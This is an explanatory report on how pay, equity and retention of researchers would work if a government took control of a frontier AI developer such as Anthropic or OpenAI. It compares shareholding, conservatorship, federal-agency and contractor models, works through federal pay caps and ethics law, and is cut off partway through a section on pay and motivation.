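# Pay and staff retention at a government-controlled AI developer

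## Who employs the staff when a state controls an AI developer

A government-controlled AI developer is a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models, and whose main decisions a state can direct through ownership, legal powers or a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, were still in private hands in November 2026. Proposals to change that multiplied during the year. Most concern who would own the shares or choose the board, and few cover who would employ the researchers and engineers or what they would be paid.

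A state that takes control of an AI developer can seize its data centres, copy its model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and replace its directors, but it cannot keep the staff as easily. In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment bars forced labour, so unless the government conscripts them, researchers who dislike the new arrangement can resign and look for work at a rival.

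Taking control of the company itself might be cheap. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of an imaginary firm with 100 million shares at $2 each. The state would pay $200 million for the whole firm, but only $102 million for the 51% that lets it hire and fire the board. The gap is much wider under Anthropic's plans for its stock-market listing, in which one special share lets a trust appoint most of the directors and another carries 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has any claim on the company's economic value, so a government that seized just those two might owe far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic aimed to list. Porcaro expects lawsuits and thinks a court might be sceptical. He also notes, in passing, that "engineers could flee".

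In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who had worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, assumes that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite any law that stands in its way. This seems right for shares and buildings, but changing the law is much less help with staff, since a new law can change who employs them without giving them a reason to stay.

Pay is one reason for staff to leave. Frontier AI staff receive much of their pay as equity (shares or rights to shares), which for some is worth millions of dollars, while ordinary federal pay scales stop well below $300,000 a year. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages, and an employee who leaves early usually loses whatever has not vested. This gives staff an incentive to stay. A takeover that wipes out the shares, or leaves them worth little, removes that incentive just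 when the state needs it. The state can try to replace it with retention awards, which are money or shares that a worker receives only by staying until a set date or finishing a set task.

### Five forms of control

The term "nationalization" is a poor guide to who employs an AI developer's staff. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* observes that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. By default, staff are paid under the rules of their employer of record, the body that legally employs and pays them, regardless of who directs their work.

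When the state becomes a shareholder by buying or taking stock, the company remains the employer, and staff keep their contracts and equity. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the US government already has stakes of some kind in roughly 20 private companies. One is the chipmaker Intel, which still employs its own engineers. The value of the government's position in Intel rose from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The Royal Bank of Scotland likewise remained its staff's employer after the British state took a majority stake in 2008.

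People disagree about how far owning shares in a company leads to controlling it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns that a government share in profits "inevitably" becomes a say in direction. That looks too strong, given how many public pension funds hold stock without running the companies. Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, worries instead that ordinary shares with limited voting rights may give the state too little power. He wants a golden share, which gives its holder control rights out of proportion to any money invested, like the one the US government holds in US Steel. Under either arrangement, the company still employs the staff, but Congress can attach pay conditions to public money, as it did for firms that took aid from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the 2008 US fund for rescuing financial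 and car companies.

In a **conservatorship**, a government agency takes legal control of a company and runs it, while the company and its shares continue to exist. The Federal Housing Finance Agency took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac this way in September 2008. Their staff remained company employees, and the agency gained a say over executive pay. Shareholders in a conservatorship lose any control over what happens to their shares, which matters a good deal to people who took their pay in shares. Existing US conservatorship laws cover banks, credit unions and housing-finance bodies, so a new law would be needed to cover an AI company.

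Congress can also create a government corporation by statute and give it its own pay system. The usual example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal electricity producer founded in 1933. Its workers are federal employees, but its board sets their pay under the TVA's own law instead of the ordinary federal scales. Workers at Amtrak, the passenger railway that Congress also set up by statute, are not federal employees. A new AI corporation could therefore have any pay system that Congress was willing to vote for. It would probably have no private shareholders, and therefore no equity to offer staff.

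**Contractor-run laboratory.** A management and operating contractor is a university, company or consortium that runs a government-owned laboratory and employs its staff. All but one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories work like this. One of them is Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers nuclear weapons. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a Sandia paper, identifies its writer in the acknowledgements as an employee of National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a wholly owned subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell. The laboratory kept operating when that subsidiary took over the contract, and became the employer, from a Lockheed Martin subsidiary in 2017. The government reimburses the contractor for salaries only up to a reimbursement cap, the most it will repay for one employee's yearly pay. The contractor pays anything above the cap from its own money.

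**Federal agency.** If the developer became an agency or part of one, its staff would become ordinary federal employees. By default, they would be paid on the General Schedule, the standard scale for white-collar federal staff. Their pay would be limited by the Executive Schedule, a separate five-level scale for senior officials. Level IV caps General Schedule salaries, and level I generally sets the aggregate pay limit, which is the yearly maximum for salary, bonuses and allowances combined. Congress has passed exceptions, called special pay authorities, that let an agency pay specified kinds of staff above the ordinary scales.

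An agency cannot offer its staff equity. Federal conflict-of-interest law also bars officials from working on matters that affect their own holdings, so staff who build AI models and kept shares in an AI company from their old job could be unable to do most of their work.

| Form of control | Employer of record | Pay rules that follow | Equity for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | The company | The company's own, plus any limits that Congress attaches | Continues |
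| Conservatorship | The company | The company's own, under the conservator's supervision | Continues on paper, at an uncertain value |
| Government corporation | The corporation | Whatever its founding law provides | Probably none |
| Contractor-run laboratory | The contractor | The contractor's own; the government repays up to the cap | None in the laboratory |
| Federal agency | The US government | General Schedule, or a special pay authority where one applies | None |

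A state can also direct a developer without changing who owns it or who pays its staff. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the Defense Production Act may let the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence, and heavy use of such powers could come close to nationalization in practice. In early 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Anthropic's legal complaint, which documents the threat and an ultimatum. If the government had carried out the threat, Anthropic's staff would initially have had the same employer and the same pay, though they could still have quit over the work.

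### Why control is a live question in 2026

The most detailed proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, which his office announced on 18 June in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, and a commission would vote the shares to block some company decisions and push for others. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

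The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold at $200 million in yearly AI receipts and contains no provision on staff pay. The companies would presumably continue to set pay, with the public as half-owner. But the bill would still affect staff financially, because if a public fund ends up with half of a company, everyone else's stake, including employees', is half as large as it was.

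President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, saying on 5 June that the government might take equity in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Lichtenberg reports. The talks behind this were about companies handing over shares voluntarily, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. The only figure to emerge is from a Financial Times report, relayed by Tom's Hardware, that OpenAI had discussed giving up 5%, worth about $42.6 billion. A stake of that size would not by itself give the government control.

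Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took public questions on X while OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon. He said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) were a government project, but added, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory.

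Others want the government to act if the companies fail commercially. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the research side into something like national laboratories and running the data centres like public utilities. Unusually, they also address pay, which they would align with the civil service. By late October, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was calling for nationalization without waiting for the companies to fail.

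### Four positions on pay

The first of four positions, held by Schneier and Sanders, is civil service pay. Staff would move to the government's ordinary pay scales, and those who found the pay too low would go elsewhere. The second would also make the staff government employees, but would pay more for scarce skills by using special pay authorities or passing wider ones. The third is a contractor-run laboratory, where a university or company would employ the staff and the government would repay most of the cost. The fourth would leave everyone on the company's payroll at market rates, with as much of the equity as survives, and the state would exercise control through the board or the law.

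Much of the disagreement is about facts, and four questions do most of the dividing.

The public may not accept high pay at a company that the state controls. In March 2009, bonuses at AIG, an insurer that the US government had rescued, caused a national uproar. Anyone who favours market pay at a state-controlled AI developer has to explain why the public would react less angrily.

The firms that received exceptional TARP aid provide evidence on whether pay limits make people leave and, if so, which people. From June 2009, a Treasury official called the Special Master set or approved top pay at these firms. Heavy staff losses there would count most against civil service pay, while light losses would weaken the case for every costlier arrangement.

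Any special pay arrangement that works in its first year may still not last, because one vote or one scandal can end it. An engineer offered a retention award that pays out in three years has to guess whether the next Congress will honour it, and may discount the offer heavily.

It is also unclear how much money matters to these staff. Some of them plainly care about what their work is for. During the Pentagon dispute, according to Slashdot, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their bosses to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so this is weak evidence about who would resign. If strong feelings about purpose do govern the decision, some researchers might take a large pay cut to work on a public project they believed in, and others might leave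 a state-controlled developer at any salary.

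## What frontier AI staff are paid

In November 2026, news reports put the average Anthropic employee's wealth at about $44 million. This was the value of shares that staff had built up since joining, so a government that took over the company would not have to pay anyone that much each year. Staff could still lose some of these shares.

Reports on AI pay tend to mix up four amounts: cash salary, the yearly cost that employers record for new share grants, the value of earlier grants at the company's current share price, and one-off offers made to lure a few people from rivals. For one person, the largest of these can be a hundred times the smallest.

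### Salary

Salaries are the easiest part of pay to look up, because California requires most employers to include a salary range in each job advert. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) found that many OpenAI roles start above $200,000. Anthropic's 2025 adverts for interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, gave a range of $315,000 to $560,000.

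Salary alone would therefore put many researchers above the ordinary federal ceilings. Most of the gap between their total pay and those ceilings comes from equity, which the advertised ranges leave out. If they earned only salary, a fairly modest exception to the pay rules might be enough to keep them.

### New shares granted each year

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000, according to financial data that OpenAI showed to investors and the Wall Street Journal obtained. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* compares this with stock pay at 18 large technology companies in the year before each listed its shares. Those companies spent about 6% of revenue on stock pay, compared with 46.2% at OpenAI. OpenAI's stock pay per employee was about 34 times what was typical at those companies.

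The OpenAI numbers were projections for the year, but they fit figures published later. An average of $1.5 million for 4,000 people is $6 billion, or 46% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

This average covers everyone from office staff to chief scientists, so it is a poor guide to what a researcher gets. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that research scientists at a well-funded late-stage startup could get grants of $2 million to $4 million. Spread over the usual four years, such a grant comes to $500,000 to $1 million a year, less than OpenAI's average for all its staff.

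Newer figures from OpenAI's British subsidiary are higher still. It employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each (roughly $3 million), according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). A Chinese news report, *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (东方财富网, 2026), says this included £87.3 million in wages and about £168 million in share awards, or nearly £800,000 and £1.5 million per person. The wages are so far above the advertised American salaries that they presumably include large cash bonuses. A small office may also have an unusual share of senior researchers, so the British average is not a reliable guide to pay across the whole company.

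Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which it updated at the start of November 2026. The company reported $1.7 billion in staff compensation for the third quarter. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates this as $106,920 per employee per month. That is about $1.28 million a year. The calculation appears to use Anthropic's end-of-September headcount of 5,300. Since the company was hiring quickly, its average headcount during the quarter was probably lower and the cost per employee somewhat higher.

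Even at these rates, staff are not Anthropic's main expense. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its revenue in the quarter at $17.0 billion, so compensation took about a tenth of it. Short-term computing alone cost about three times as much as the staff. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of the 2025 hiring contest, argues that a company that spends tens of billions on data centres can reasonably spend a small fraction of that on the people who use them. A government that took over a developer would have to pay for both, and the computing bill would be much larger.

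### Shares already held

Company accounts normally value a share award at the share price on the day of the grant. Investors valued Anthropic at around $58 billion in spring 2025, and its November 2026 listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. For an employee who received shares in spring 2025, that rise can turn yearly pay of a million dollars or so into a holding of tens of millions.

The usual estimate for Anthropic's staff is $232 billion in total, or roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees, as in Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains where the number comes from. Anthropic's final prospectus lists two kinds of award:

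- **Options** on about 1.77 billion shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average.
- **Restricted stock units** covering about 1.03 billion shares. Each unit is a promise of a share, which the employee receives after working for long enough.

At the listing price of $83, the combined 2.8 billion shares come to $232.5 billion, before tax and before the $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise all the options.

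More importantly for retention, none of the restricted stock units had met their service condition on the day of the listing. At $83 each, they were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee, so over a third of the $44 million was still conditional on staying. The proportion is probably higher, since some of the options are likely to be unvested too. The $44 million also leaves out any shares that staff already owned, so it may understate their wealth.

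The value of the average employee's stake also depends heavily on the share price, changing by about $530,000 for every dollar. It was about $59 million at the first public trade, at $111.50 a share. Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), reducing the average to about $43 million. The average employee had lost nearly $16 million on paper in four trading days, about twelve times the yearly cost of employing one.

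*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) claims in its headline that staff gained $430 billion "overnight". That total includes the seven founders, who held about $20 billion each at the listing price. The money also did not appear overnight, since investors had valued the company at $900 billion earlier in the year.

Individual holdings also varied very widely. The prospectus gives only totals, but Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, estimated how the Anthropic holdings divide. *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires* (Firoz, 2026) reports Hill's estimates that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million, and 600 more than $100 million. CNBC counted at least 400 in the top group. Since 2,800 is just over half of 5,300, the median holding by these estimates was above $10 million,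 though probably not by much, which is around a quarter of the mean.

Most of the variation comes from when people joined. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that staff who arrived in 2023 or 2024 could end up far better off than more senior people who arrived in 2026. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its current staff have been there for less than two years. A retention plan built around the average holding would fit very few of them, because early staff have far more money than recent hires, who have far more of their shares still to vest.

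### One-off offers

The largest pay figures in the news come from the summer of 2025, when Meta recruited from its rivals to staff a new research group. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Some included upfront cash and compensation for the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving their employer.

The size of Meta's offers is disputed. In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was misrepresenting the offers. He said that only a few senior people had terms on that scale and that the money was not a simple signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, publicly denied that they had received $100 million for signing.

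A similar argument arose over Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. A Meta spokesman called the description inaccurate. Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta a few months later.

Altman had reason to overstate Meta's offers because large sums could make recruits look mercenary, while Meta had reason to understate them because its existing staff might ask for the same. Most plausibly, a few people did get offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in stock that would vest over several years and on conditions. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, one year into a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Unless the contract was very unusual,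 that person collected much less than the reported sum.

Few people received such offers. The Decoder reports that more than 20 of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 staff went to Meta. But the offers also affected pay for other staff, because OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. A state-controlled developer might lose a handful of people to offers that no public body could match, and then face demands from the remaining staff for raises, though smaller than those offers.

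### How shares hold people in place

Equity retains staff mainly through **vesting**. In the usual American arrangement, a grant vests over four years. Nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter of the shares vest at once (the "cliff"), and the rest vest monthly or quarterly. Companies often add new grants, each with its own schedule, so that a valued employee always has unvested shares to lose by leaving.

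OpenAI has loosened this arrangement for new staff. In 2025, it cut the wait before the first shares vest from a year to six months, and in December it dropped the wait altogether. The change makes it safer to accept a job there, since a new hire who leaves or is fired after a few months keeps some shares. It also gives new hires less reason to stay through those months, so OpenAI apparently decided that recruiting was a harder problem than retention.

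A **lock-up** is a period after a stock-market listing during which existing holders may not sell. Anthropic's ends in stages. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading (also reported in Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), and they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the wider timetable from the prospectus. Up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the listing price, could be sold from the first day. More can be sold from four dates between 15 December and 2 February, another 1.7 billion after the annual results, and the remainder in stages over the following year.

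A lock-up mostly delays when staff can sell their shares and does little to stop them leaving. Someone who resigns during the lock-up still owns any vested shares and can sell them once the restriction ends. Anthropic's first-day release covered former employees as well as current ones. The end of a lock-up could still lead staff to leave, because people who were waiting for cash before changing their lives then have it.

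**Tender offers** are sales, arranged by a private company, in which staff can sell their shares, usually to outside investors. Without them, employees can own valuable shares but have little cash. They may even owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). By June 2026, OpenAI had held at least eight tender offers in five years, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. Anthropic held its first in May 2025 and another in early 2026.

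OpenAI's October 2025 sale was by far the largest of those eight. About 600 people sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other 525 sold an average of about $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for at least two years could take part, which gave newer staff a reason to wait. Сарычева reports in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* that OpenAI has since completed another sale, of $7 billion, and that its listing may slip to 2027.

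Tender offers can encourage staff to stay or to leave. Wilson treats them as a way to keep people, since staff who can turn some shares into cash have less reason to resent a long wait for a listing. But 36氪 raises the worry that people who are financially secure may not want to keep working punishing hours. Past sales also matter to a government because anyone who sold $8 million of stock in 2025 keeps that money whatever happens to the company, and can afford to leave a job that has become unpleasant.

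### One researcher's package

A hypothetical researcher joined a frontier developer two years ago on a salary of $400,000. The company granted her 100,000 shares, vesting evenly over four years. At $40 a share, the grant was worth $4 million, the top of Tully's range. The share price has since doubled to $80. Anthropic's share price rose by much more over a similar period. The researcher has sold no shares and received no further grants.

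| Part of the package | Value when granted | Value today | If she resigns today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 vested shares | $2 million | $4 million | She keeps them |
| 50,000 unvested shares | $2 million | $4 million | She loses them |
| Salary, per year | $400,000 | $400,000 | It stops |

A newspaper could fairly call her an $8 million researcher, but she would forfeit only the unvested $4 million in shares if she resigned. A rival that wants to hire her has to compensate her for those shares, as Meta did for some of its recruits, and then match her pay from that point on.

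The amount she would forfeit by leaving also shrinks as her shares vest. In a year, another 25,000 shares will have vested, so at the same share price she will own $6 million of stock and forfeit only $2 million if she leaves, unless the company has given her a new grant. If the share price fell to $40, she would forfeit $2 million by leaving today instead of $4 million. Someone who joined five years ago and whose shares have all vested might be worth $100 million and forfeit nothing.

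Her yearly pay depends on which share price is used. At today's price, the 25,000 shares that vest over the next year are worth $2 million, so staying for that year is worth $2.4 million to her, including her $400,000 salary. Half of the $2 million comes from a rise in the share price that her employer never promised. At the grant price, which company accounts use, the same shares are worth $1 million. This figure is better for comparisons with other pay scales because it is what the employer agreed to pay, and it is close to the average of about $1.28 million that Anthropic spends per employee. With her salary, it brings her yearly pay to $1.4 million.

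## The case for civil service pay

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the US government to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies. They argue that staff should then receive civil service pay rather than keep their current pay, because taxpayers would be funding the work. They would also refuse payoffs to executives and investors. They offer staff the mission instead. Both companies began with promises to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, and a public agency could pursue that aim without having to satisfy shareholders.

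The August 2026 proposal was for a case in which the companies fail commercially. Their shares would then be worth little, and the remaining private labs might no longer pay so well, so staff would have fewer places to go. Three months later, Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion. A government that took over a developer now would put staff on civil service pay while rivals still wanted to hire them.

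Some arguments for civil service pay hold even without a crash. Part of what a startup pays in shares compensates staff for the risk that the shares will become worthless. Staff at a public agency do not carry that risk, so they have a weaker claim to the reward. Taxpayers would also save money, though the saving would be small next to the computing bill. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost about $6.8 billion a year, and at $250,000 each they would cost about $1.3 billion.

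Another argument for civil service pay is equal treatment. Under the General Schedule, two people at the same grade and step in the same city earn the same salary, and anyone can look up the amount. If a state-controlled developer paid its engineers five times what the government pays the scientists who test the same models, those scientists would resent it, and the best of them would probably apply for jobs at the developer.

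Civil service pay also fits the long-standing principle that public servants should not profit from the decisions they make for the public. A researcher who owns $4 million of a developer's shares stands to gain by judging its new model safe to release. Finally, modest pay might put off people who mainly want money and leave the agency with those who care about the work. Economists have tested this last claim in the field.

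### What the ordinary pay rules allow

The General Schedule has 15 grades with ten steps in each. Agencies grade each job by its difficulty, and employees move up the steps mostly with time served. Employees also receive a locality payment on top of the national rate. In 2026 this payment ranged from 17.06% to 46.34%, according to *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026), a notice from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. The San Francisco area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, gets the highest locality rate.

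The cap takes effect almost immediately for senior staff. In OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026), grade 15 starts at $184,950 and by step 3 reaches $197,200, the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule. The other seven steps and the top two steps of grade 14 pay the same amount, so a manager and the engineer who reports to her can earn identical salaries. Without the cap, the top of grade 15 would be about $240,000. Agencies can get higher "special rates" for occupations in which they struggle to hire, but according to OPM's *Maximum GS Pay Limitations*, level IV caps those too.

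Above grade 15 there are senior-level posts and "scientific and professional" posts, and the latter would suit a leading researcher. Both pay up to $228,000 (level II) if the agency has a certified performance appraisal system, and up to $209,600 (level III) if it does not. Neither gets locality pay, so a chief scientist would receive nothing extra for living in San Francisco.

Bonuses count toward the aggregate pay limit in section 5307 of title 5 of the US Code. For most staff, the limit is level I of the Executive Schedule, which OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists as $253,100. For senior staff under a certified appraisal system, it is the Vice President's salary, $292,300.

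| Post | Highest salary in 2026 | Limit on the year's total pay |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule, San Francisco area | $197,200 | $253,100 |
| Senior or scientific post, no certified appraisal system | $209,600 | $253,100 |
| Senior or scientific post, certified appraisal system | $228,000 | $292,300 |

The limit covers salary, performance awards, and recruitment and retention incentives, but not student loan repayments or severance pay. The agency holds back anything above the limit and pays it at the start of the next calendar year, when it counts towards that year's limit, according to OPM's *Aggregate Limitation on Pay*. If the employee leaves federal service, then after a 30-day break, the agency must pay everything it still owes.

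Agencies have two kinds of bonus that could help keep AI staff. A retention incentive can be worth up to 25% of salary for one person, or 10% for everyone in a group, and OPM can raise either limit to 50% for a critical need. But an agency cannot pay the money in advance or promise it to someone who has not yet joined, according to OPM's *Retention Incentives likely to leave the Federal service*. The agency can also cancel the incentive for management reasons, in which case the employee keeps what she has earned but cannot appeal.

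At the top of the General Schedule, a 25% retention incentive is worth $49,300 and brings the year's pay to $246,500, just inside the limit. A 50% incentive is worth $98,600, but only $55,900 of that fits under the limit, so the agency would have to hold back the other $42,700 each year. After four years, the agency would owe the employee about $171,000, and she could collect it fastest by resigning, so the incentive would partly reward her for leaving.

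Recruitment incentives are more flexible, because an agency can pay them at the start. The normal maximum is 25% of salary for each year the recruit agrees to serve, for up to four years. Since 13 February 2026, agencies have been able to double the yearly rate on their own authority, though the total still cannot exceed one year's salary, according to *Final Regulations on Recruitment and Relocation Incentives* by OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2025). Agencies previously had to ask OPM for the higher rate, and they rarely did. Government Executive (2025) counts 15 approvals at six agencies since 2008. The paperwork may have deterred them, so the new rule could lead to wider use.

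Recruitment and retention incentives would do little for a senior AI researcher. On a salary of $197,200, the largest possible recruitment incentive is a one-time total of another $197,200. The aggregate limit leaves room for only $55,900 a year, so she would not receive the last of it until her fourth full year, however quickly the agency wanted to pay. She also could not start receiving a retention incentive until the service period for the recruitment incentive had ended. To offer much more, an agency would need an exception to these rules, such as OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority*, a 2026 regulation for specially designated posts.

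### Shares and outside pay

Former company staff would also come under criminal conflict-of-interest laws that are new to most of them. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code bars federal employees from taking a substantial personal part in any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. It also counts the interests of a spouse, a child under 18, and any employer with which the employee is discussing a job, so a researcher in job talks with Google would have to step back from matters that affect Google. Breaking the law can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the breach is wilful.

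Regulations exempt diversified funds, and holdings of listed shares worth no more than the low tens of thousands of dollars. An agency can also grant a waiver if it decides that an interest is too small to affect the employee's judgement, but that would be hard to justify for shares worth several million dollars.

Section 209 bars anyone except the government from paying federal employees for their government work, and it applies to the giver as well as the recipient. A foundation, a group of former shareholders or a wealthy donor therefore could not top up salaries at a federal AI agency. The section exempts people who serve without pay. It also exempts "special government employees", but they generally serve for no more than 130 days a year, which is too few for a full-time research team.

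In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), however, the Supreme Court held that section 209 did not cover lump sums that Boeing had paid to five executives leaving for government posts at lower salaries, because they were not yet government employees when Boeing paid them. A developer could presumably make similar payments to its own staff just before they transferred.

An official who has to sell shares can postpone capital gains tax on the sale by getting a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics. The official must get the certificate before selling and put the proceeds into US government securities or diversified funds within 60 days. The tax falls due when the official sells those new investments. Henry Paulson, the head of Goldman Sachs, used this arrangement for shares worth nearly $500 million when he became Treasury secretary in 2006, so it can work for fortunes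 as large as those made in AI.

### The example researcher in federal service

The researcher from the earlier example has 50,000 vested shares and 50,000 still to vest, each half worth $4 million. Suppose the government moves her research group into a federal agency, while the company stays private and sells the models the group develops.

She would have to sell her vested shares, because almost everything she worked on would affect the company's value. If the shares were worth $60 each on average when they vested, selling at $80 would give her a gain of $1 million and a federal tax bill of up to about $238,000. A certificate of divestiture would let her defer that bill, but it would not refund the income tax she owed when the shares vested, and she would miss any further rise in the share price. Still, she would be $4 million richer than most new civil servants, and the sale would not hurt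 her much.

The unvested shares are the bigger loss. By default she would forfeit all $4 million, because she would no longer work for the company. The company could agree to let them go on vesting, but then she would have a large interest in its success that she could not sell, and section 208 would bar her from doing her own job. Section 209 could also apply if the arrangement looked like a reward for government work, although it exempts genuine benefit plans run by a former employer, and lawyers could dispute whether this was one. Paying her off before the transfer, as Boeing did, would be simpler, but it would leave her with $8 million before tax and no financial reason to stay.

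A government that bought the whole company would avoid some of these problems, because an employee's shares would turn into cash. She would then have to worry only about her other investments, such as shares in a rival or in the chipmaker Nvidia.

Whichever route the government took, her pay would fall steeply. Her salary would drop by half, from $400,000 to $197,200. With shares valued at the grant price, her total yearly pay would fall 82%, from $1.4 million to $246,500, if she received the normal retention incentive. If the agency gave her a top scientific post and paid her the maximum of $292,300, the cut would still be 79%.

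The government already hires highly educated people for less than they could earn elsewhere. In *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024), the Congressional Budget Office compared federal staff with private employees at large firms who had similar education, occupations, experience and locations. Among those with a doctorate or a professional degree, such as a law or medical degree, federal staff earned an average of $62.30 an hour, 29% less than the $87.40 earned by their private counterparts. Benefits cost about the same in both sectors, so the gap in total compensation was 22%.

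The comparison leaves out stock options, which CBO expected to matter little on average but which are the main factor in the pay gap for AI staff. The averages also hide a wider gap at the top, where the best-paid tenth of private workers with these degrees earned far more than the best-paid tenth in government. Federal pay has also been falling relative to private pay. In 2011–2015, federal staff with only a bachelor's degree earned 5% more than similar private workers, but by 2022 they earned 10% less, mainly because Congress and presidents approved raises smaller than private wage growth. The across-the-board raise for 2026 was 1%.

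Job security makes up for some of the difference. CBO judged federal jobs safer than many private ones, but that was before the large federal staff cuts of 2025, and a researcher deciding today might value that security less. If the usual 22% discount applied to the example researcher, she would earn about $1.1 million. Civil service pay would give her less than a quarter of that, so the government's record of hiring scientists cheaply is only weak evidence that it could keep her.

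### Does modest pay attract more committed people?

The best evidence against this idea comes from Mexico, where the government was hiring 350 agents for a regional development programme. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the effects of randomly varying the advertised salary between recruitment sites. Of the 106 sites, 65 offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) and 41 offered 3,750, according to J-PAL's summary. All 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that tested their intelligence, personality and inclination towards public service.

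Higher pay brought in better applicants. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* reports that applicants at the high-wage sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, had higher IQ scores, and scored higher for conscientiousness and emotional stability. Most importantly for Schneier and Sanders's position, they were no less motivated to serve the public, and slightly more so by the exam's measure. Applicants for government jobs have a reason to sound public-spirited in an exam, but that was true at both wages, so it probably does not explain the result.

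The programme then made job offers at random, and people were more likely to accept at the higher wage. *Strengthening State Capabilities* puts the elasticity of labour supply at around 2, meaning that a 1% rise in pay increased the number of willing workers by about 2%. If that relationship held for much larger changes in pay, an 82% cut would leave the employer with about 3% of its workforce. This figure is not a reliable estimate for AI staff, because the experiment compared two wages only 25% apart, in a very different job. The result still suggests that a large pay cut would make it harder to find willing staff.

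Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found the opposite effect on motivation in Uganda. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting village health promoters, who visit households to give basic health advice and care. They receive no salary and earn money by selling goods such as soap and cooking oil. The terms were the same in every village, but promoters' earnings varied a lot, so BRAC could truthfully advertise different figures. It chose at random whether to mention the highest, average or lowest earnings of existing promoters in each village.

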